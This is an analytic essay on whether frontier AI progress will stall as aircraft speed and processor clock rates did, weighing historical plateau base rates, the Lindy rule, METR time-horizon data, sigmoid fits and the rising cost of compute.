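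Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026 have about 10 trillion parameters, based on how large a model the available computing power could train and run. Memory is no longer the limit it was, since two of the newest server racks can hold about 27 trillion parameters. His estimate assumes that companies used their hardware as efficiently as possible, so it is better evidence of what they could have built than of what they did build. Even if he is right, the largest models are about a hundredth of the size that the old trend would have produced.

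The need to store facts is also a reason to want larger models again. Li found that newer models of a given size reason much better than older ones but are no better at recalling obscure facts, and Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed that result. A model can learn a general method for solving equations and apply it to any number of cases, but it has to store the founding year of each university separately.

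Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run Epoch knew of by mid-2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 24 times Nesov's estimate for GPT-4. Nesov estimates that the largest runs behind 2026 models used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. For a time, developers used the added computation for more text and more reasoning practice instead of more parameters.

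Model size did stall, but it was a poor guide to what the models could do, and training computation kept growing throughout. The stall lasted about two years, whereas airliner speeds have stayed flat for six decades. This episode shows that one measure of AI can level off while capability continues to rise, but other measures could still stall for different reasons.

### Limits of the newer methods

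The methods that replaced increasing model size may reach their limits sooner than it did. Narayanan and colleagues expected reasoning to help most where answers are easy to check, and much less in writing or translation. A model that has never seen an idiom in a rare language can't work out its meaning by thinking for longer. They also noted that reinforcement learning had produced spectacular results in computer games about a decade earlier, but these had not carried over to other tasks.

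How much repeated attempts help depends on how accurate the checker is. Suppose again that 10% of attempts are correct, but that the checker accepts 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the checker accepts 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 69% of the time, no matter how many attempts the model makes. In realistic programming tasks with a slightly faulty checker, Narayanan and colleagues found that results began to get worse after about ten attempts.

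Two years of further progress count against the more pessimistic reading of this argument. In 2024 they observed that reasoning models did badly as agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. On a test of reproducing published research, o1-mini scored 24% and the ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet 38%. They expected developers to solve this, and developers have. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's model put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checkable form in 30 hours. But a computer can check that work perfectly, so the result also fits their view of where reasoning would help most.

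Longer reasoning takes more time and money. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task in tests by the company Artificial Analysis. If the next improvement required ten times as much reasoning, a task would take seven and a half hours and cost $265 at the same speed and price. Some customers would pay that for a difficult proof, but few would for an everyday question. Computation is getting cheaper, which raises this limit.

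Growth in training for reasoning is also limited. A company that spends 1% of its training computation on reasoning can increase that amount 50-fold by raising the share to half. After that, reasoning training can grow only about as fast as the company's total training computation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* warns that growth in the total could slow too, because the top companies may use a much larger share of the world's AI chips within a few years. They would then have to wait for manufacturers to produce more, and the industry already invests almost $1 trillion a year.

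## How often performance trends stall, and for how long

Estimating how often progress stalls requires a sample that includes periods when it continued. Airliner speed, clock rates, crewed spaceflight and model size are not such a sample, because they are familiar examples only because they stalled. The closest approximation to one suggests that an improving metric has about an 18% chance of stalling within five years. The Lindy rule, which estimates how long a trend will last from its age alone, gives the AI trend an 8% to 69% chance of ending within five years, depending on when the forecaster thinks it began.

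### Eighteen plateaus in eleven metrics

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts collected eleven series of historical data on technological performance. They contain 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years. Four of the plateaus lasted five years, and three lasted 45 years or more. Together, the eleven metrics spent about 45% of the time on a plateau.

The land speed record stalled three times in a century, for 12 years from 1909, 24 years from 1939 and 27 years from 1970. Heninger counts the 45 years from 1937 as a plateau for the longest bridge span, although the record rose slightly in that time. Lasers raised the record for the brightest artificial light ten-billion-fold in 16 years, but the record then stayed the same for 19 years from 1976. The record energy of particle accelerators never stopped rising, but it rose more slowly for five years from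 1935 and for 20 years from 1960. The total of 18 plateaus includes both slowdowns.

The longest plateau is in crewed altitude, where the record had stood for 53 years when Heninger published the collection. Artemis II has since beaten it by 1.6%. Whether so small a gain ends a plateau is a matter of judgement, as is much else in the collection, because Heninger picked out the plateaus by eye and did no statistical analysis. At least three were still going when the data ended, so the true average is longer than 21 years. The plateaus are also not independent. Five of the 18 began between 1937 and 1943, and the Second World War may have contributed to several.

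Heninger also lists possible explanations for the plateaus, such as physical limits and regulation, but does not say which applied to each one. The collection therefore gives no base rate for stalls caused by cost, law or weak demand, the kind that aircraft speed is supposed to illustrate.

### A rate of 4% a year

The averages are enough for a rough estimate of how often stalls begin. Twenty-three periods of progress averaging 20 years make 460 years of progress, during which 18 plateaus began. That is one for every 26 years of progress, or about 4% a year. The chance of a stall within five years is then

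1 − e^(−5 × 18/460) ≈ 18%

This assumes that the risk is the same every year, so a trend in its second year is as likely to stall as one in its fiftieth. It also assumes that all the metrics stall at the same rate and that the new trend does too. A stall here lasts at least five years, since Heninger's list has none shorter, so the two-year pause in the growth of language models would not count.

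Small changes to the list make little difference. Leaving out the two accelerator slowdowns lowers the estimated five-year chance of a stall from 18% to 16%. The lack of information about what caused the plateaus matters more. If half of them had non-physical causes, the five-year chance of a stall from such causes would be about 9%, but nobody has established the actual share.

### Deriving the Lindy rule

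The Lindy rule takes its name from a New York deli, by way of an anecdote about how long comedians' careers last. Suppose a trend will last T years in total and a forecaster comes across it after t years, at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed, t/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which is the same as saying that t/T is no more than t/(t + s). So

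chance of lasting at least s more years = t/(t + s)

The astrophysicist Richard Gott reasoned this way on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later.

Astral Codex Ten applies the rule to AI by dating the current trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. This gives a 2/9 (22%) chance that the trend ends within two years and a 5/12 (42%) chance that it ends within five. Dating it from 2012, the year of AlexNet, doubles its age and lowers the five-year figure to 26%.

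| Start of the trend | Age (years) | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, Intel's first microprocessor | 55 | 4% | 8% |
| 2012, AlexNet | 14 | 13% | 26% |
| 2019, the usual start of the "scaling era" | 7 | 22% | 42% |
| September 2024, the first reasoning models | 2.25 | 47% | 69% |

There is a case for each of these dates. Choosing the earliest means treating AI as part of the long growth in computing, and choosing the latest means treating the faster rise of Epoch AI's index as a new trend. The rule provides no way to choose between them. This is the reference class problem again, with a start date to choose instead of a class.

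The rule also counts a trend as ended when it speeds up, as the earlier trend in Epoch AI's index did in 2024, so these percentages are not quite the chances of a stall.

The phrase "about as long again" can refer to either the median or the mean of a trend's remaining life, and writers often quote the rule without saying which. In the formula above, the median equals the trend's age, while the mean is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that for the mean to equal the age instead, the chance of lasting s more years has to be the square of t/(t + s). A seven-year-old trend would then have a 66% chance of ending within five years, rather than 42%.

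### When the rule is justified

Random timing is one way to derive the rule. Another starts from a constant yearly risk k that the forecaster does not know. If k were known, the chance of lasting t years would be e^(−kt). If every value of k from 0 to some maximum K is equally likely, the average of these chances is

(1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

which is soon very close to 1/(Kt). Dividing its value at t + s by its value at t gives t/(t + s) once more. In this version the trend does not get any sturdier with age. Its survival is simply evidence that the risk was low all along. Ord finds that older things can be expected to last longer even when the risk itself rises over time, as long as it rises no faster than a power of time. If it rises exponentially, as the risk of death does in old age, the effect disappears.

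The Lindy rule and the 4% rate are two cases of one formula. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) estimate the chance of no event in the next s years, after n events in N years, as (1 + s/N)^(−n). With 18 plateaus in 460 years, this gives an 18% chance of a stall within five years, the same as before. When there have been no events, they count one imaginary event so that the estimated chance of an event is not zero, and the formula becomes the Lindy rule. Most of the gap between 18% and 42% therefore comes from basing the first figure on 460 years of other technologies and the second on seven years of AI.

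Sevilla and Erdil warn that the imaginary event makes the rule perform badly when the observation period is short and there is reason to expect a long wait. A seven-year-old trend is such a case if other technologies stall only once every 26 years on average. A forecaster who accepts AI Impacts' collection as a fair comparison should therefore put the risk well below 42%.

The physicist Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, rejects the rule as a general method. He gives the example of a woman celebrating her 50th birthday, to whom the rule gives an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. The rule fails here because people know roughly how long humans live. Caves concludes that the rule is justified only when the forecaster can identify no past or future time scale for the thing in question. He also objects to treating the observation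 as if it came at a random moment, since someone who knows that the Wall is eight years old is no longer seeing it at an unknown point in its life.

Ord agrees that the rule can be very inaccurate but says it is always well calibrated. If someone guessed every year that each person would live as long again as they already had, half of all the guesses would be too high and half too low, though many would be far off. Gott's own tests also show how imprecise the rule is. He predicted 95% ranges for 44 Broadway plays, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within their ranges. But each range ran from 1/39 of the play's age at the time to 39 times that age, and Caves points out that anyone could give a range that wide without any analysis.

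For AI, forecasters do know some time scales. They estimate that developers will run short of new text, or have to wait for chipmakers, in a few years. The rule best suits someone who distrusts all such estimates, and even then it is a starting point that further evidence should change.

### Falling costs and record performance

Statisticians have studied larger samples, mostly of costs. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) gathered the inflation-adjusted unit costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six forecasting rules by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data up to a past date and comparing it with what happened. Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production grows, performed best. A generalised Moore's law, under which costs fall by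 a fixed percentage each year, was close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), they also tend to miss in the same direction, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that a forecast is right.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast the errors should grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady downward drift. For a forecast h years ahead based on m years of data,

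mean squared error is proportional to h + h²/m

The h term accounts for random shocks, which pile up from year to year. The h²/m term accounts for error in the estimated drift, which is added again every year. With five years of data, the formula gives 10 for a five-year forecast and 100 for a 20-year one. These are squared errors, so the typical error is about three times as large for the longer forecast. More than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies matched this pattern of growth. Their errors were larger overall than the formula implies, because good years tend to follow good years.

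Some of the 53 cost trends changed direction, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless. When forecasts looked more than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, although few series were long enough to test this. The price of solar modules had been falling by about 10% a year, and Farmer and Lafond estimated a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

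These results make progress look steadier than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a cost that fell and then stalled for long enough could fail the same test. The sample may therefore leave out some of the stalls a forecaster wants to count.

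Performance changes less smoothly than cost. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tracked the best product on sale in each of 25 technologies, including lamps, batteries, printers and computer memory. Performance typically stayed flat for a while and then jumped. The average wait between jumps ranged from 1.25 years for magnetic storage to almost 20 years for incandescent lamps. The researchers also held back the last five years of data and tested how well different methods predicted them. Assuming no change gave a median error of 0.24 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.45 for extending an exponential trend. Their model, which predicts both the waits and the jumps, did slightly better, at 0.20.

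The usual wait for a better incandescent lamp was thus about as long as the average plateau in Heninger's collection. Some of those plateaus may also have been normal gaps between jumps rather than signs of a problem. Telling the two apart requires a long history, which a young technology does not have.

Costs probably improve more smoothly than performance records because so many people can lower them. Any producer can find a saving, and every buyer wants a lower price. A record rises only when somebody pays for a project that beats all earlier ones, and few people need a bridge longer than the world's longest. Costs can also improve while a record does not, as when the price of reaching orbit fell but the crewed distance record stayed the same.

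AI has both cost metrics, such as the price of reaching a given benchmark score, and records, such as the best score on Epoch AI's index. Forecasts of what the most capable models will do depend on records, so the reassuring results for costs do not directly apply to them. But the index has risen in frequent small steps, with several companies competing for the lead, so it resembles bridge spans less than most records do.

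### The trends people remember

The choice of examples may bias the 4% rate more than the arithmetic does. Eight of Heninger's eleven series come from an earlier AI Impacts project that looked for sudden jumps in technological progress, and a metric that advances in jumps is likely to have flat stretches between them. A reader raised a similar objection to the LessWrong essay *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, which uses the same project. The project leaves out technologies such as computers, guns and mobile phones that developed without such jumps.

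Memory works in the same direction. People remember Concorde and the Moon landings because what followed surprised them, whereas a trend that simply carries on gives nobody a reason to write about its end. Solar modules became about 2,300 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, yet writers who expect AI to level off seldom bring them up. (Even that trend was uneven, and prices strayed well above it for some years in the early 2000s.)

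The number of transistors on a chip is an even better counterexample, because it comes from the same industry as the famous stall in clock rates. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) lists transistor counts among the rapid improvements that continued for many decades. A writer can therefore use the same processors as an example of a stall or of lasting progress, depending on which measure they cite.

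People who expect trends to continue also choose their cases selectively. Astral Codex Ten lists forecasts that wrongly predicted that a trend would level off, including United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon stabilize. Those forecasts are memorable because they failed, and the list does not show how many similar ones came true.

The sample would be fairer if the metrics were chosen before anyone looked at how they turned out. Without such a sample, we can only estimate how much the choice could matter. For example, adding ten trends that each ran for 50 years without a stall would keep the number of plateaus at 18 but raise the total years of progress to 960. The chance of a stall within five years would then fall from 18% to 9%.

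## The claim that AI will level off as aircraft speed did

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cited aircraft speed as evidence that AI progress could stop without warning. They were writing mainly about the scaling of models and training runs, and model size did stop growing for about two years, but capability kept rising. In March 2023 the leading model succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 4 minutes, and by February 2026 the leading model did so at tasks that take about 12 hours. A 2026 paper found signs of levelling off in the same data, but its result depended on a handful of recent models, and newer ones soon rose above its curve. It is harder to answer the objection that AI capability has no natural unit, so a bend in a graph may come from the choice of scale.

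### The chart of record speeds

In May 2024 Narayanan posted a thread with a chart of record aircraft speeds, which rise for decades and then go flat. He thought it more likely than not that AI scaling had already run out. In an essay later that year, he and Kapoor added processor clock rates as a second example. They argued that every exponential trend ends, that the end can't be predicted from the trendline, and that its timing is ultimately a business decision. Chipmakers stopped raising clock rates because further gains were costly and mostly pointless, and in the aircraft market fuel efficiency became more important than speed. They thought language models might scale up roughly another hundredfold, or no further.

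They also gave reasons specific to AI. Larger models predict the next word more accurately, but no law guarantees that better prediction will keep producing new abilities. Developers were already using all the readily available text. If models can do little beyond the tasks that appear in their training text, more text will stop helping once it adds no new tasks.

Fuel efficiency explains why airliners reached their present cruising speed by about 1960 and got no faster, but the chart shows record speeds, which military aircraft set and which stopped rising in 1976. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the fastest aircraft are all military, and concluded that the 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight could not have caused the plateau. That is a good argument, but it also rules out airlines' fuel bills as the cause of the plateau in the records.

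Past trends in aircraft and processor speeds did not show that progress was about to level off, but Dennard's team and the economists who doubted supersonic airliners did warn of limits. Still, knowing the causes did not guarantee a good forecast. Intel's engineers understood the problem of heat and still expected 10 GHz processors.

### Scaling and capability since 2024

The claim about scaling has held up poorly for training computation and better for model size. Nesov estimates that the largest training runs behind 2026 models used about 60 times as much computation as GPT-4's. Scaling had therefore not run out in May 2024, and developers have since used up most of the hundredfold increase that the essay allowed for at the high end. But the essay also noted that leading models were getting smaller, and it correctly expected training computation to keep growing anyway.

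Narayanan and Kapoor saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence (by one common definition, AI that can do any economically valuable job as well as a person). That claim still stands, because much of the progress since late 2024 came from training models to reason. They did not predict that capability would stop improving, and even thought models might learn from their own output in areas such as programming, though not in open-ended work like translation. But anyone who read the aircraft chart as a forecast that capability would level off was wrong, because the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen from GPT-4's 126 to 174.

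By December 2024 their view of scaling had softened, and they were calling it premature to declare scaling over. They remain sceptical of the most dramatic forecasts, and their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" is a standard counterpoint to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast.

### METR's time horizon

Much of the later argument is about one graph published by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure that the graph plots, the 50% time horizon. METR's researchers calculate this horizon in three steps.

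1. They pay skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks they have no usable times and rely on an expert's figure.
2. They run each AI model several times on every task, and a program checks the results.
3. They fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length.

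The curve is

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where σ is the sigmoid function, t is the length of the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance is 50%.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. On the fitted curve, each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by about 43%. GPT-5's chance would be 36% on a task of about four and a half hours and 24% on one of about nine.

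A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. It doesn't mean that the model can do half of everyone's two-hour jobs, because, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are cleaner than most real work, and the times are those of a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer, who doesn't know the project.

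| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h |

From GPT-2 to GPT-4 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 about every four and a half months. The growth rate is more reliable than the individual figures, because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles all the horizons without changing the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.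 The reanalysis could not rule out that METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would change the doubling time.

### A sigmoid through 15 models

Ge and colleagues took the 15 models that METR counted as the best of their time, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted the curve

h = γ × σ(δ1 × d + δ2)

Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ1 and δ2 set how steep the curve is and when it bends. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The horizons are evidently in minutes, so the two curves typically missed by about 5 and 18 minutes.

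The fit implies that the time horizon would level off a little above three hours. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which the fit places in June 2025. The horizon was 92 minutes for o3 that April and 110 minutes for Grok 4 that July, so the curve must have passed through about 100 minutes in June. Seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its graph at about five hours.

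Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which multiplies two kinds of progress:

h = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

The first factor is the ability of the underlying language model, and the second is what reasoning training adds. The two are multiplied because reasoning is useless without a good base model but greatly improves one. With both factors modelled as sigmoids, the fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Progress would then level off unless there were another breakthrough of similar size. This version is harder to refute because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026.

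The team acknowledges that they tested the curves on the same 15 points used to fit them, and that their own models have more parameters, which makes a close fit easier. They also acknowledge that they offer no evidence that abilities multiply, and that the errors are not comparable, because they fitted each curve by minimising a different quantity. With exponentials for both factors, the second model's error is 2,875, eight times that of METR's simple exponential. But METR's curve is a special case of that model, with γ2 set to zero, so a fit that minimised this error could not have done worse than METR's. The comparison therefore partly reflects how the team fitted each curve.

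Their stated conclusions vary in strength too. They call continued exponential growth plausible, but the conclusion describes growth as "plateauing or possibly linear".

### Why the last few models decided the fit

The mean squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models, because their horizons are much longer. Suppose a curve is 20% too high for each of the five models below.

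| Model | Horizon (minutes) | Squared error | Share of total | Share of total using logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.00004 | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.04% | 20% |
| o3 | 92 | 339 | 22% | 20% |
| Grok 4 | 110 | 484 | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 751 | 48% | 20% |

When error is measured in minutes, the three models from 2025 account for almost all of it. Estimating GPT-2's horizon at one minute, which is 30 times too long, would add less error than missing GPT-5's horizon by one minute. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, where a 20% miss counts the same for every model.

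METR (2026) reports confidence intervals that often extend a factor of two in both directions, so the uncertainty in minutes grows with the horizon. It therefore makes more sense to measure error on a logarithmic scale than in minutes. The drawback is that GPT-2, which could manage only two-second tasks, then has as much influence as GPT-5 on a forecast of what comes next.

The recent models could hardly have settled the matter anyway. An exponential that passes through o3's 92 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5's 137 in August never falls more than about two minutes below a straight line between them, which is far too small a difference to see in such uncertain measurements. METR declined to fit a sigmoid for a related reason. The left half of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

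### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in May 2026. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but denies that anyone can tell from this when it will. His main examples are the United Nations' birth-rate projections and the forecasts of solar installations, which kept predicting a levelling-off that did not come. He grants that birth rates must stop falling at some point and may already have done so in South Korea. He puts the paper by Ge and colleagues first on his list of misidentified sigmoids.

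He then argues that anyone who says AI will never reach some worrying level should justify the claim. If they have a model of AI progress, they should show how it treats the growth of data centres and improvements in algorithms, and why it differs from existing forecasts. If they have no model, they should explain why they don't start from the Lindy rule, which would give a seven-year-old trend about seven more years.

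This is a fair demand of anyone who is sure that AI will stop short of a given level. It applies less to Narayanan and Kapoor, who said only that the trend might be over and that nobody could tell in advance. Anyone who is sure that growth will continue owes the same kind of explanation.

Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper by Ge and colleagues, showed that the simple sigmoid was wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model's horizon. Even the low end is well above the sigmoid's three-hour ceiling, and above the roughly four hours expected by then if horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 reached half that within weeks.

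### Was there a limit to aircraft speed?

Alexander explains the airspeed record as a series of technologies, each replaced by a better one when it reached its fundamental limit. Propellers fit this account, but the end of the series doesn't, because the SR-71 and the X-15 both flew faster than the limit he gives for ramjets.

Alexander imagines an engineer who could have calculated the limit, and an economist who could have predicted that no country would pay to go beyond it. Only the economist would have forecast the plateau for the right reason. Robert McNamara and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change were real forecasters of this kind, since both considered cost when they judged the prospects of faster airliners. These cases support Alexander's wider point that the best way to predict a plateau is to understand what drives the trend.

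### After METR ran out of hard tasks

METR's original graph ended in May 2026 with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. METR warned then that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because none of its roughly 230 tasks was longer than 30 hours. If a model can do nearly all the tasks, its horizon is longer than they are, but the test can't measure how much longer.

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the model a roughly on-trend advance, though Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success in open-ended research. In November, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a program can check. Anthropic could review and edit that summary, and METR approved the final text.

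A new version of the graph followed on 20 November, with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially. The models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the weak results on open-ended work did not surprise him.

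The new graph counts against the second model of Ge and colleagues, which predicted that growth would slow from about July. But the evidence covers only a few months and mainly concerns the kind of task that reasoning training helps most. The results on judgement show a low level of ability, but only a series of models that all did equally badly would show a plateau.

There is also some evidence that progress has sped up. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

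Data from everyday work look very different. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about tasks inside their own companies. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's estimate grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

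The size of the gap is uncertain because the 26.7 hours is an estimate based on Epoch AI's index, not a METR measurement. Slow growth over four months is also weak evidence of a plateau, since staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve. But Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of ordinary work.

### A scale without a natural unit

Speed has a natural unit, so an aircraft flying at 600 mph covers twice as much ground in an hour as one flying at 300. Critics of AI measurement object that capability has no such unit, so the shape of its growth depends on which measure is plotted. Epoch AI's index has an arbitrary scale. METR measures tasks by how many hours they take people, but a task that takes one person two hours may take another four.

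For example, the move from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added about seven hours to the best time horizon, more than the total gain from all earlier models. Hardly anyone would say that one update was a bigger advance than everything from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. Counting doublings seems more reasonable, since the update accounts for 1.3 of the more than 14 since GPT-2, but on that scale the exponential becomes a straight line.

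Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that doubling a task's length does not always make it harder by the same amount. They re-estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was at the lower end of the easier range in 2023 and o3 was well past it by 2025, so part of the apparent acceleration after GPT-4 may come from measuring ability by task length. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

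The claim that AI is improving half as fast as before needs an agreed scale, but the claim that it has stopped improving does not. A sigmoid's percentage growth rate falls from the beginning and has halved by the inflection point. The curve that Ge and colleagues fitted therefore has no inflection point when plotted on a logarithmic scale, and the inflection date of 6 June 2025 appears only when the graph is in minutes. If new models were no better than old ones, however, they would get the same score on any scale that ranks models correctly.

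A test can also make progress appear to stop when it hasn't. Once models can do nearly all the tasks, their scores bunch together at the top whether or not the models are still improving. If METR had kept using only its old tasks, its graph might have flattened in 2026 for that reason.

The researcher David Manheim made a related point in reply to the comparison with aircraft and processors. Any given metric for AI will probably hit a limit, because tests have a maximum score, their questions leak into training data, and some of the questions are faulty. But developers want useful systems rather than high scores, so when one metric stalls they can pursue the same goal in another way, as chipmakers did. Manheim concludes that limits on the metrics need not be limits on capability.

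Model size is a good example of what Manheim describes. But if a rising metric can always replace a stalled one, no evidence could show that progress had ended. Replacing the metric also doesn't give everyone what they wanted. Airlines made flights cheaper and longer instead of faster, which was little use to a passenger who needed to cross the Atlantic in three hours. Someone who wants to know whether AI will learn to choose good research directions needs to pick a test of that ability before seeing the results.

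## Whether the causes of these stalls are present in frontier AI

The rising cost of the next step is the cause of the other stalls that is most clearly present in AI. The leading developers triple or quadruple their spending on computing every year, and they can't keep that up for many more years. Buyers are still interested, whereas the US government lost interest after the Moon landings, and the laws that would limit AI development are still proposals. AI models also help build better models, which could delay a stall, though the evidence so far is mixed.

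| Metric | What stopped it | Who decided | What improved instead | What restarted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner cruising speed | Fuel cost near the speed of sound | Airlines and manufacturers | Fuel use, range and fares | Nothing so far |
| Supersonic passenger service | Fuel use and small payload, made worse by noise rules | Airlines and governments | Cheap subsonic travel | Nothing so far, though the US may relax its ban |
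| Processor clock rate | Heat, once voltage stopped falling | Chipmakers | Number of cores, graphics processors | Only slow growth since |
| Crewed distance from Earth | Loss of political interest after the race to the Moon | Mainly the US government | Satellites, probes and long stays in orbit | Steady funding from Congress for one rocket |
| Language model size | Cost of running large models | A few AI developers | Training text, reasoning and distillation | Probably servers with more memory |

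In each case, somebody judged that the next gain was not worth the cost. Physics made it expensive to build faster aircraft and processors, but engineers could have built them with more money.

AI does not seem to be near a physical limit either. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, says that the human brain uses about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ over the first 30 years of life. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times that total. By this argument, developers already have enough computing power for human-level AI but lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

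Erdil also estimates the chance of finding one by 2030. Evolution found the brain's algorithm with at most 10⁴⁵ operations, a bound he takes from thermodynamics, while AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total by early 2025. He assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to be any power of ten in between, and that the total will grow 1,000-fold by 2030. That growth would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives a 16 to 20% chance. He then halves this to allow for errors in the model. The assumption of equal likelihood is a guess, so the percentage deserves little weight. The example of the brain is stronger evidence, because it shows that no physical limit lies below human ability.

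### The cost of the next step

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, puts Anthropic's growth at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold. If its spending kept growing fourfold a year, Anthropic alone would be spending $1 trillion a year by about the end of 2028, slightly more than the whole industry invests now. A year later it would be spending $4 trillion, roughly an eighth of the US economy. Growth this fast therefore has to slow within about three years, even if every model sells well.

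The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI, the total computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the computation used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. At these rates, the largest run's share of the world's capacity almost doubles each year. If the largest run used 3% of that capacity, the largest run a little over five years later would need all of it.

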